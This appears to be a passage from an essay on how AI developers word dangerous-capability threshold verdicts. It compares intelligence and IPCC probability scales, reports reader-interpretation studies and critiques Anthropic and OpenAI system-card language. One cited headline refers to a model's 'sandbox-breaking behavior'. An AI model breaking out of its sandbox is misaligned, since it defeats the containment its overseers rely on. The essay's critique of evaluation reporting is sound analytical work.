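| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
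| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These bands meet at their edges, whereas the IPCC's overlap. An American analyst who writes "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, so readers know the analyst does not mean 95 percent. The two scales also define the same words differently, so a 15 percent chance is "very unlikely" under the directive but only "unlikely" under the IPCC's rules.

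The American scale also has no term for a probability below 1 percent, so a developer would have to use a number to report a likelihood that low.

Under the directive, analysts should also name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and explain how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should identify indicators that would change the judgment or make it more or less certain. They should consider plausible alternatives, especially when an improbable event could have severe effects, and explain how and why a judgment differs from the previous one. They should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

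These requirements would improve most threshold verdicts more than a table of likelihood terms would. If a board knows that a verdict depends on one assumption about a proxy task, it can ask someone to test that assumption. Choosing an indicator in advance also makes it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result.

ODNI has amended the directive at least twice since August 2022, but neither amendment changed the passage on uncertainty, which still has its 2015 wording. One amendment changed the role of ODNI's ombuds, an official who handles complaints about biased or politicized analysis. The other requires annual training in the standards, following a December 2022 law. The DoD Office of Inspector General had found that several military intelligence organizations did not train new analysts in the standards during the pandemic. A later list, the Federation of American Scientists'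 *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no replacement for the directive, but it also omits both amendments, so it could have missed a newer version.

### Why likelihood and confidence go in separate sentences

The 2015 directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule grew out of complaints from senior officials who couldn't tell what such sentences meant. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to separate the two statements in the President's daily briefing and in the National Intelligence Council's products. The directive extended the rule to all agencies.

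Readers can confuse confidence with likelihood when one sentence states both. For example, they could take "We have moderate confidence that an invasion is likely" as a weaker form of "an invasion is likely", as if "moderate" reduced the odds. The National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI gives a clearer example. Its first sentence states that Sylvania "probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", and a second sentence states the confidence and the reason for it.

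American intelligence agencies state the likelihood in one sentence and their confidence in the next, whereas the IPCC puts the confidence level in parentheses after the likelihood, as it did for climate sensitivity. The IPCC's format keeps the two together when someone quotes the finding. It also fits the idea, found in the 2018 proposal to reform the IPCC's method, that confidence describes the whole probability statement. The American format leaves more room to explain the confidence level, but a journalist or a busy official can quote the first sentence and drop the second.

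The American form seems better for a threshold verdict, as long as the second sentence comes immediately after the first and gives a reason. "Our confidence is low because we ran only one small trial" is much more useful to a board than "(low confidence)".

The rule has not ended the confusion. The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in late 2018. The university's paper suggests that analysts tend to default to "moderate". It discusses whether to improve the guidance, make the confidence levels more rigorous, replace them or do nothing.

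The paper also argues that the two scales are not fully independent, because the same evidence affects both. It calls saying that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and then expressing low confidence nonsensical. This is right for an unusual event like an invasion, since only strong evidence could make it almost certain. But a rare event can be very improbable even when nobody has studied the particular case. Most small language models almost certainly can't help build a new pathogen, and an evaluator could say so before testing one. Combining "almost certainly not" with low confidence becomes suspicious when a model is close to the frontier, because past models are then a poor guide and the judgment needs evidence about the model itself.

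### The British yardstick

British analysts use a probability yardstick from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a government office that sets standards for intelligence analysis. The yardstick has seven bands with gaps between them.

| British term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
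| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The gaps in the British scale separate neighboring terms, so a change of term normally reflects a shift of at least five points. An American analyst whose estimate moves from 19 to 21 percent, by contrast, has to change "very unlikely" to "unlikely" for a shift of only two points. The gaps are less awkward than they look, because an analyst who rounds to the nearest five percent will nearly always land inside a band. Kent's scale also had gaps, including one between 12 and 20 percent.

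Some estimates fall between the ranges that the terms cover. An evaluator who thinks there is a 7 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold must choose between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely", and either choice changes the estimate. This matters most at the low end, where an increase from 5 to 10 percent doubles the risk. The simplest solution is to print the number.

Kent would probably have objected to "realistic possibility" because it puts an adjective in front of "possibility", but unlike "serious possibility", it has a published range. The range helps only readers who have seen the table, so a developer that borrows any of these scales should say which one it is using.

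### "Low confidence" in the headlines

In August 2021 ODNI published a summary of the intelligence agencies' views on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from natural exposure to an infected animal. One agency judged with moderate confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. Analysts at three others could not reach a conclusion.

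On February 26, 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Energy Department, previously undecided, now thought a laboratory leak was the most likely origin of COVID-19. The department had low confidence in this judgment, a detail included in the article but not in the headline. Some politicians treated the news as confirmation of a leak, while some commentators dismissed it because the confidence was low.

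Both reactions were mistaken. The department presumably did think a leak was more likely than a natural origin, and its low confidence doesn't make that conclusion false. But low confidence does mean the evidence was so weak that a modest amount of new information could reverse the conclusion. Other agencies still favored a natural origin, also with low confidence, so readers shouldn't put much weight on which conclusion made the news.

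In January 2025, the CIA changed its position and said with low confidence that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one, though both remained plausible. News outlets again ran headlines saying the agency favored a leak, although many mentioned the low confidence.

The agencies' wording contributed to the problem. Both the 2021 summary and the CIA's statement put confidence and likelihood in the same sentence, which seems contrary to the directive, although "more likely than" arguably compares two explanations rather than giving a degree of likelihood. More importantly, "more likely" could mean 51 percent or 95 percent. If an agency had moved from 45 to 55 percent, the public would have seen it switch sides even though its view had barely changed.

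A developer can create the same impression by reporting only "crossed" or "not crossed". A small change in its estimate can then look like a reversal, and a large change that stays on one side of the threshold can go unnoticed. The developer can avoid this by publishing the old and new probabilities with the reason for the change.

### Rewriting a threshold verdict

Here is an invented verdict of the kind that a developer might publish:

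> After extensive testing, we have moderate confidence that Model C is unlikely to have reached our biological threshold. Some results were ambiguous, and there is still a serious possibility of meaningful uplift. Out of caution, we are releasing the model with enhanced safeguards.

A reader can't tell whether "moderate" describes the odds or the strength of the evidence. "Serious possibility" could mean any probability from 20 to 80 percent, as it did in 1951. The developer doesn't give its reasons or say what would change its mind.

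Suppose that the evidence consists of one uplift trial and reviews by two outside experts, who disagree. Under the directive's standard, the developer could write:

> It is unlikely (20 to 45 percent) that Model C has reached our threshold for helping novices make a known biological weapon. Most of our evaluators put the probability near 30 percent. Our confidence in this judgment is low because the evidence is limited and indirect. In our only uplift trial, 21 of 60 people succeeded with the model and 15 of 60 without it, a benefit of 10 percentage points (95 percent interval about −6 to +26). For safety, the participants did a harmless laboratory task, which we assume is about as hard as the corresponding weapons work. If the weapons work is easier, the model is more likely to have reached the threshold than we estimate. One outside reviewer thinks the model has likely reached the threshold,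 because it corrected mistakes that usually stop novices. The other thinks this very unlikely, because participants still failed at the hardest steps. We plan a second trial with 200 people in each group. A benefit above 20 points would probably move our judgment to "likely", and one below 5 points would probably move it to "very unlikely". In May we judged Model B very unlikely to have reached this threshold. We used the same method for Model C, and our judgment is less favorable because of the trial results.

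The rewritten verdict lowers the confidence from moderate to low because one small trial and two conflicting reviews are hardly enough for "moderate" under the National Intelligence Council's definitions. It also puts the safeguards in a separate statement because, under the directive, analysts must not let a preferred policy influence their judgments.

A board that would halt development above 30 percent still needs a number, because it can't decide whether to stop from the word "unlikely" alone. The estimate is near 30 percent, so the decision is close, and the board has a reason to wait for the planned trial's result before it allows a release.

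## Do readers understand these words as they are meant?

The scales used by climate scientists and intelligence analysts work only if readers attach roughly the same numbers to the words as the writers do. Writers can't take this for granted, since Kent's colleagues all approved one phrase while the odds they had in mind ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Psychologists have since shown people sentences from official reports and asked what probability the writers meant. Many readers who see only the words give a probability outside the official range. Printing numbers beside the words helps considerably, but some readers still answer outside the range.

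### Readings of IPCC sentences

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60 percent of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and moved a slider to show the probability that the authors meant. They also gave the lowest and highest values that the authors could have intended. There were four groups:

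- One group saw only the words.
- Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time by clicking a button.
- A third saw the official range in the sentence, next to the term.
- The last saw a narrower range, 5 or 10 percentage points wide, taken from inside the official one.

Of the readers' best estimates, 53 percent fell outside the IPCC's range when the sentences contained no numbers, compared with 41 percent when they did. The clickable table helped only slightly.

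| Term | IPCC range | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the terms to be closer to the middle of the scale than intended. Without numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Even when the sentence included "less than 10 percent", the median reading of "very unlikely" was 17 percent. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent.

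If directors misread threshold verdicts in the same way, one who takes "very unlikely to have crossed" to mean 33 percent would worry too much about a fairly safe model, and one who takes "very likely to have crossed" to mean 65 percent would worry too little about a dangerous one.

To get enough negative terms, the researchers reversed several IPCC findings, which produced awkward double negatives such as the statement that tropical cyclones are unlikely not to become more intense. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives probably don't explain the whole pattern.

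Budescu's team then ran a larger study, published in 2014, in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences. One group had the IPCC's table, and the other saw the numerical ranges in the text. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the ranges in the text raised the share of readings that matched the official range from 16 to 32 percent for "very unlikely" and from 19 to 37 percent for "very likely". The gains were smaller for "unlikely" (37 to 43 percent) and "likely" (38 to 48 percent). Printing the ranges also made readings more similar across languages.

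Most interpretations still fell outside the intended range even when the sentence included it. Likely causes include vague language and motivated reasoning, in which people answer according to what they already believe about the climate. The IPCC's notation may also confuse people, because "greater than 66 percent" doesn't make clear whether the range ends at 90 or 100. Other research found that interpretations shifted less toward the middle when the text gave both ends of the range, as in "66–100 percent".

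The problem also appears in health research. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies in which people put numbers on such terms. "Very likely" averaged 84 percent and "rare" averaged 10 percent, with wide variation around both. Several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person uses a term fairly consistently but that people differ a good deal from one another, although other studies dispute the consistency. If people are consistent, the misunderstanding is hard to notice, because a reader who always uses a term the same way has no reason to suspect that the writer uses it differently.

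### Changing the definitions to fit the readers

If readers won't adopt the official meanings, an organization could define the terms as readers already understand them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) note that official scales vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them. They built scales from the numbers people attach to the terms. For the climate terms, they set the boundaries using American answers and checked them against Australian and British ones. According to Budescu, about 40 percent of readers' interpretations matched the new ranges, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's. Printing the numbers produced roughly the same gain in the 2014 study.

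Such a scale would still be a poor fit for threshold verdicts. In everyday use, the terms at its ends cover broad ranges, so it would have no word for a likelihood as low as the 1 percent cutoff in the earlier cost example.

### Where to put the numbers

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American intelligence scale on 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating. For each statement, they gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability that the report's authors meant.

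The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one. For example, if the official range is 5 to 20 percent and a participant answers 1 to 15 percent, the two ranges together span 19 percentage points and share 10 of them, so the overlap is 53 percent.

| Where the official numbers appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
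| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that opened when the reader hovered over the term | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

The brackets doubled the overlap, while the link and the box barely helped. One reason is that fewer than half of the participants with a link opened the table, and those who did looked at it for an average of only two of the eight statements. But even among participants who used the definitions, the overlap was only 44 percent with the link and 49 percent with the box. If a developer defines its terms in an appendix to a 200-page system card, most readers will probably not see the definitions.

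Participants did much better here than in the IPCC studies. Wintle and colleagues credit this partly to the American ranges, which don't overlap, and partly to their more sensitive measure. Their readers also departed from the scale in a different way, taking "unlikely" and "likely" to be more extreme than the official ranges suggest. When asked what "unlikely" meant outside any report, they answered 22 percent on average, near the bottom of the official range of 20 to 45 percent. So if an evaluator means 40 percent but writes only "unlikely", many readers would think the probability is about half that.

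In a later experiment, about 1,200 adults in Canada and the United States read an invented forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast expressed the probability as a term from NATO's scale, the term with its numerical range, or the range alone. Readers who saw only the range interpreted the probability as consistently with the scale as those who saw both, so adding the term did not improve their understanding of the probability.

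Readers who saw only the word gave median readings close to 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely", although they had seen NATO's list of terms moments before. About 11 percent of them answered roughly 50 percent with almost no range around it, compared with 0.3 percent of the readers who saw numbers. Some people may not translate such words into numbers at all, and may answer "50" to mean they don't know.

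The order of word and number also matters. The European food safety document *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues in which people said which outcome a phrase referred to. After "unlikely (20% chance)", they tended to pick outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. After "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one. Readers seem to give most weight to whatever comes first, which favors putting the number before the word.

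A range in brackets is also ambiguous. In "unlikely (20 to 45 percent)", the numbers define the word, but a reader can easily take them as the evaluators' estimate for this model. If the evaluators believe the probability is 25 to 35 percent, they should print that range. Budescu recommends letting authors give a narrower range when their evidence supports it, and the Illinois experiment suggests that readers would notice. When the sentence contained a narrow range for "very likely", the typical volunteer's own range shrank from 23 points to 11.

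### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead readers to think about different things. Psychologists call this directionality. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed it by asking people to complete sentences. People tend to complete "There is a chance of a flood, because" with reasons why a flood might come, such as heavy rain, and "A flood is unlikely, because" with reasons why it won't.

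The wording of a probability affects people's choices. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues recount, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would work as when told this was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same numerical probability. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, describes a computer game in which players were less likely to leave an area when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability" of happening.

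That 2025 paper reports eight new experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 British residents read climate projections that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Both phrases suggested a probability of around 20 percent, but 97 percent of the "unlikely" group explained the statement by giving a reason the event might not happen, compared with 20 percent of the other group. Participants also judged whether a scientist who used the phrase in a panel discussion agreed with the other scientists. When the phrase was "unlikely", 48 percent thought the scientist disagreed, compared with 22 percent for "a small possibility".

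Another experiment added numbers and attributed every statement to the IPCC. The 802 participants estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree and said whether the statement made them think of the event happening or not happening.

| The IPCC's statement | Scientists who would agree, out of 100 | Readers who thought of the event happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely global warming will reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
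| There is a small probability global warming will reach 3 °C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability global warming will reach 3 °C | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that global warming will not reach 3 °C | 40 | 39% |

The effect on concern is less clear. Concern about climate change was about the same after all four statements, but in the next experiment, with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". The effect on perceived agreement weakened or vanished when the projected change was larger than readers expected.

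A developer reporting a low probability has to choose between phrases like "It is unlikely that the model has reached the threshold" and "There is a small chance that the model has reached the threshold." The first leads a director to think of reasons why the model hasn't reached it, and the second leads them to think of reasons why it has. A company that wants to release the model has an incentive to use the first, and could do so without stating anything false.

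Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases like "a small probability", so that people don't dismiss severe events that may well happen. They accept that "unlikely" suits unsupported claims that readers can put aside. For a close verdict, neither phrase is neutral, and neither is a bare percentage, which readers in the experiment treated much like "a small probability". This is another reason to give both the chance that the model has reached the threshold and the chance that it hasn't.

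"Unlikely" can also make a result seem less probable than the evidence shows. The 481 British participants looked at a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise, then chose an amount to complete the sentence. For "unlikely", 60 percent chose a value that none of the models had produced, compared with 11 percent for "a small possibility". People who understood the graph perfectly made this choice as often as those who didn't. In the invented trial from the previous section, the interval for the model's benefit ran from about −6 to +26 percentage points. If the developer called a benefit above 20 points "unlikely", some readers would conclude that the trial had excluded it.

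### What readers make of confidence levels

All these experiments concern likelihood. Researchers know much less about how readers interpret "high confidence" or "low confidence", or how often they confuse the confidence scale with the likelihood scale.

The best evidence comes from people who write such statements. Kause and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts from several disciplines who had written for the IPCC. Physical scientists knew the 2010 guidance better than the others and followed it more often. The experts based their confidence levels more on the strength of the evidence than on scientific agreement, although the guidance uses both. They also gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Their ranges only partly matched the official ones.

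Widening the range is a sensible response to weak evidence. The IPCC authors became less sure what the odds were, which differs from taking "moderate confidence" to mean lower odds, the mistake that led American agencies to separate the two statements. But the guidance has no rule for how much to widen the range, so two people who read "likely, medium confidence" can arrive at quite different numbers. If experienced authors combine the scales this way, directors who have never seen the definitions probably will too.

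The IPCC section suggested showing a board a wide range, such as "2 to 40 percent (high confidence)", which the board may also misread. Earlier research on climate forecasts, which Juanchich and colleagues cite, found that people perceive wide intervals as less certain, even though a wider interval is more likely to contain the true value. A board could therefore take the width as a sign that the evaluators don't know much, and be puzzled by the words "high confidence" beside it. The developer would need to explain beside the range that it is wide so that it covers every reasonable reading of the evidence.

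Readers seem to understand "confidence" better when the writer says what it refers to. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) split it into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the judgment. In their survey experiment, each part affected national security professionals' views of a risky decision differently. The third is often the most useful to a board because it helps the board decide whether another month of testing is worth the delay.

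### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Developers may fear that saying "we don't know" will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this worry more generally in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Some statements gave a numerical range, and others said in words that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower.

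People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This suggests that a developer would lose less trust by printing a range than by writing "some uncertainty remains". But the experiments dealt with ordinary facts and statistics, so the results may not apply to an AI company's verdict on its own product, where readers may already suspect the company of bias and the uncertainty concerns a possible catastrophe.

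Research elsewhere gives mixed results. Juanchich and colleagues cite several studies in which admitting uncertainty suggested a lack of competence and others in which it increased trust. One of the studies that found more trust, on COVID-19 vaccines, showed that openness about the vaccines' drawbacks also made people less willing to accept them. A developer's openness could likewise make a regulator more trusting of its reports but less willing to see the model released. This may be good for the public, but the company would be worse off.

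Trust also depends on what happens later. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* describes how people reward forecasters for certainty when they turn out to be right and punish them for it when they turn out to be wrong. In an earlier study of negative and positive wording for climate risks, participants found negative terms like "unlikely" more useful for making a decision. But they trusted positive terms more, and blamed a source that used them less after a decision turned out badly. So a developer that writes "unlikely" may help the board decide but receive more blame if someone later misuses the model.

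### From volunteers to boards and regulators

The people in these experiments were mostly students, volunteers and members of online panels. They read isolated sentences, had little reason to study the definitions, and couldn't ask the authors anything. Directors and regulators have staff, more time and a legal duty to take care. They are probably also better with numbers than the average volunteer. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, people with better numerical skills matched the official ranges more closely, but the correlation was modest (0.25).

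Expertise does not guarantee that people use these words as defined. Wintle and colleagues note that weather forecasters learn fixed numbers for particular phrases but still interpret those phrases differently when the context changes. The intelligence analysts studied by Ho and colleagues did not use the terms as their own organizations define them.

None of these experiments used statements about AI capabilities. How people read a term depends partly on how bad the outcome is, so the severity of a biological attack could change their reading. Readers may also disagree about what the threshold itself means, and stating the confidence as a percentage doesn't resolve that disagreement.

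Directors will probably disagree about what "unlikely" means when it appears without a number, and adding a number in the same sentence will probably reduce the disagreement. We don't know how large the improvement would be or how it would affect real decisions, because most of the experiments measured what readers thought the authors meant, and none followed a board deciding whether to hold back a product. Juanchich and colleagues call for tests on climate scientists and policymakers, who may respond differently from the British adults in their samples.

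A developer can easily test how its own readers interpret a verdict. Before a board meeting, it could send each director the draft verdict and ask what probability they take it to mean. If the answers range from 5 to 40 percent, the wording needs work, and the directors will have learned before the meeting that they understood the risk differently.

### Words against numbers

Many organizations still rely on words despite these results. Several experiments have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. Words are quicker to produce and feel more natural. They are also harder to prove wrong, which some researchers suspect is part of their appeal. There are better arguments against numbers than these, and Kent's "poets" made some of them.

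One problem is false precision. A figure such as 23 percent looks like the output of a calculation, even if three people settled on it in a discussion. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that readers may take precision as a sign of expertise unless it seems unwarranted, whereas words make it clear that the estimate is vague. False precision is a danger for a threshold verdict because the tests produce exact scores, and a reader could assume that the probability comes from them.

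A writer can make a number as vague as the evidence requires, such as "between 10 and 40 percent," and every reader can see how imprecise it is. Words often convey more vagueness than the writer intends. The IPCC wrote that recent temperatures were "very likely" the highest in 500 years. Budescu and colleagues find it hard to believe that the IPCC meant anything below 70 percent, yet a quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" that way.

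A more serious objection is that evaluators may invent the figures. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reviews evidence that people's intuitive probabilities are overconfident. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who had to state their estimates as numbers became more overconfident than those who used words, and that the weakest assessors were affected most. A developer that asks untrained staff for percentages could therefore make its judgments worse.

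This is a good reason to train the people who make the estimates and to say that the figure is a judgment. It is a weaker reason to go back to words, because an evaluator who writes "unlikely" has also made a guess, but readers can't see what it was. If the evaluators don't supply a probability, each director will invent one while knowing less about the evidence.

In the same experiments by Friedman and colleagues, professionals who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions than those who received verbal ones, and more open to gathering further information. This is evidence against another worry some officials have had, that numbers would make decision makers reckless. The participants were answering survey questions about hypothetical cases, but they were much more like the members of a board or the staff of a regulator than most people in this research.

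In the NATO experiment, people with weak numerical skills also had more trouble matching the official scale, so using words instead of numbers doesn't resolve another common objection, that many readers can't handle numbers. For the least numerate readers, a short explanation of the percentage would probably help more than a special vocabulary.

Resistance to numbers inside an organization can fade with use. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial that Barnes ran in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which his analysts added a score out of ten to their terms, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". At first the analysts disliked using numbers, especially percentages, because readers might think they had been measured or calculated. They grew used to the scores, and Barnes reported that the numbers made people pay closer attention to the analysts' judgments. Scores out of ten avoid much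 of the false precision of percentages, but they can't distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance.

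## What have AI developers written when a model was close to a threshold?

AI developers have reported their verdicts on models close to a threshold almost entirely in words, and the wording has changed quickly. In May 2025 Anthropic hadn't decided whether its newest model had reached a threshold for dangerous weapons, but it applied the safeguards anyway. By the autumn of 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI said that their best models had crossed at least one threshold, and much of the doubt was about the next threshold up.

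### Safeguards first, verdict later

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These included classifiers, programs that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, and more than 100 security controls, mainly against theft of the model. But Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed this protection. It had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need it, but warned of a "very real possibility" that models in the near future would. Kent objected to phrases like "very real possibility".

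The company said it acted early so that it could develop and test the safeguards before it needed them. It had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and it said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that the model had not. It did rule out the need for the next level of protection.

Anthropic's policy at the time seems to have required the stronger safeguards, although Anthropic presented them as voluntary. The policy required them both when a model had reached a threshold and when Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. If Anthropic did not know whether the model needed the safeguards, it could hardly have determined that the model was far enough below the threshold. This matters if someone later proposes to remove the safeguards, because a company needs evidence to drop a required precaution but not a voluntary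 one.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5 and biology. In a passage preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' web pages, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious. Definitive evidence is a high standard, so the phrase, like "not ruled out", is consistent with almost any probability that the model could give such help.

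In February 2026, OpenAI extended this treatment to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.4 as the first general-purpose model to have "implemented mitigations for High capability in Cybersecurity". That wording describes the safeguards but leaves unclear whether OpenAI thought GPT-5.4 had the capability.

OpenAI said it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but stated that they "do not reach" Critical in cybersecurity. Its reason was that Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but, in testing, could not complete the work from start to finish on their own. This is useful evidence, and more than many verdicts include. But OpenAI itself treats any round of test results as a lower bound on what users may later achieve, so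 "did not reach Critical in our tests" would have matched the evidence better.

By November 2026, OpenAI had replaced "treating" with "determined". It had "determined" that its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, met the High threshold in biology and chemistry, according to the passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also notes that the models' scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly, so the new scores alone probably don't explain the firmer verb. OpenAI may have become surer as evidence accumulated over more than a year. Outsiders have to compare several system cards to learn when and why OpenAI moved from a precaution to a finding.

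### When a clean "no" became hard

A developer that already applies the safeguards for a lower threshold loses little by conceding that a model may have crossed it. The verdict on the next threshold is harder because a "yes" would place new demands on the developer. Anthropic first had serious difficulty with this in February 2026, when it found that it could no longer cleanly rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its higher thresholds. For automated AI research, its verdict relied heavily on a survey of its own staff.

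A good reason to ask the staff is that people who use the model all day learn where it fails, whereas an automated test can't show how much further a model's ability extends once it scores near the top. But the respondents work for the company that would face the consequences of a "yes", and agreement among colleagues is weak evidence. IPCC authors would call this expert judgment, and few of them would rate it as robust evidence on its own.

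Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 used firmer language about the same model, Opus 4.6. Its summary described the model as "far from being able to fully automate" research and development in key fields, and rated the resulting risk "very low". The only sign of a problem with the evidence in that part of the summary was a hope to find new methods "as current methods saturate". METR, which saw some unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating.

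Two months later Anthropic reached the same verdict on automated research for Claude Mythos Preview, but with less confidence than for earlier models. The American intelligence directive calls for this kind of comparison with the previous judgment, but readers also need to know how high confidence was before. "Less than before" could describe a fall from very high to high or from low to very low, and the second should worry a board much more.

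Anthropic "conservatively" treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic training to make known weapons, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. It did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The word "conservatively" shows that Anthropic chose the safer side, but not how evenly balanced the evidence was.

Between those two releases, on September 1, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are one model with two levels of safeguards, released to everyone as Fable and to vetted users as Mythos. Anthropic now wrote that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" but that it fell short of CB-2, and added, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty". In the same sentence, Anthropic announced that Fable 5.1 would have the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

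This summary is better than most because it gives a verdict on each threshold, admits doubt and names the action. It is still hard to use:

- "This judgment" could refer to CB-1, to CB-2 or to both. "Moderate confidence" was ambiguous in the same way in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. The doubt presumably concerns CB-2, since the safeguards for CB-1 were already running, but a board shouldn't have to guess.
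- "Some" uncertainty has no defined size.
- Anthropic's gloss on CB-1 is looser than the threshold in its policy. The summary refers to "meaningfully" helping someone synthesize a known weapon. Under the policy, the help has to be significant, and the person must also be able to deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe.

A developer's safeguards sometimes reveal more about a model's risk than its threshold verdict does. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), classifiers on Fable block most biology research tasks, and Anthropic supplies an answer from Opus 5 instead. Anthropic treats both models as CB-1 and not CB-2, but it lets Opus 5 answer questions that it blocks Fable from answering. It apparently considers Fable more dangerous in biology, a difference that the threshold labels don't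 show.

### What would have changed the answer?

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but this time the published evidence is detailed enough to show how much judgment the decision required.

Anthropic gave people 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Graders then scored the reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

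- Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports. For Opus 5.5 the figure was 8.4 days.
- Of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 said so.
- No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical details mattered.

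The first two results suggest a large and growing benefit to experts, who did work in about two working days that would otherwise have taken three weeks. The other two suggest that the benefit falls short of CB-2, which describes a substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists. Someone who relies on such a specialist needs a plan that works, so feasibility seems the better guide, and the verdict looks reasonable. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, but he asks what score would have triggered the threshold and describes the process as gathering data and then deciding by feel.

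His complaint is fair. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that a feasibility score of, say, 6 would count as strong evidence for CB-2, a score of 3 would have supported the "no" much better. Without a score set in advance, if each new model looks only moderately better than the last, none will appear to cross the threshold. Anthropic also rewrote the CB-2 threshold during 2026, which makes verdicts even harder to compare over time.

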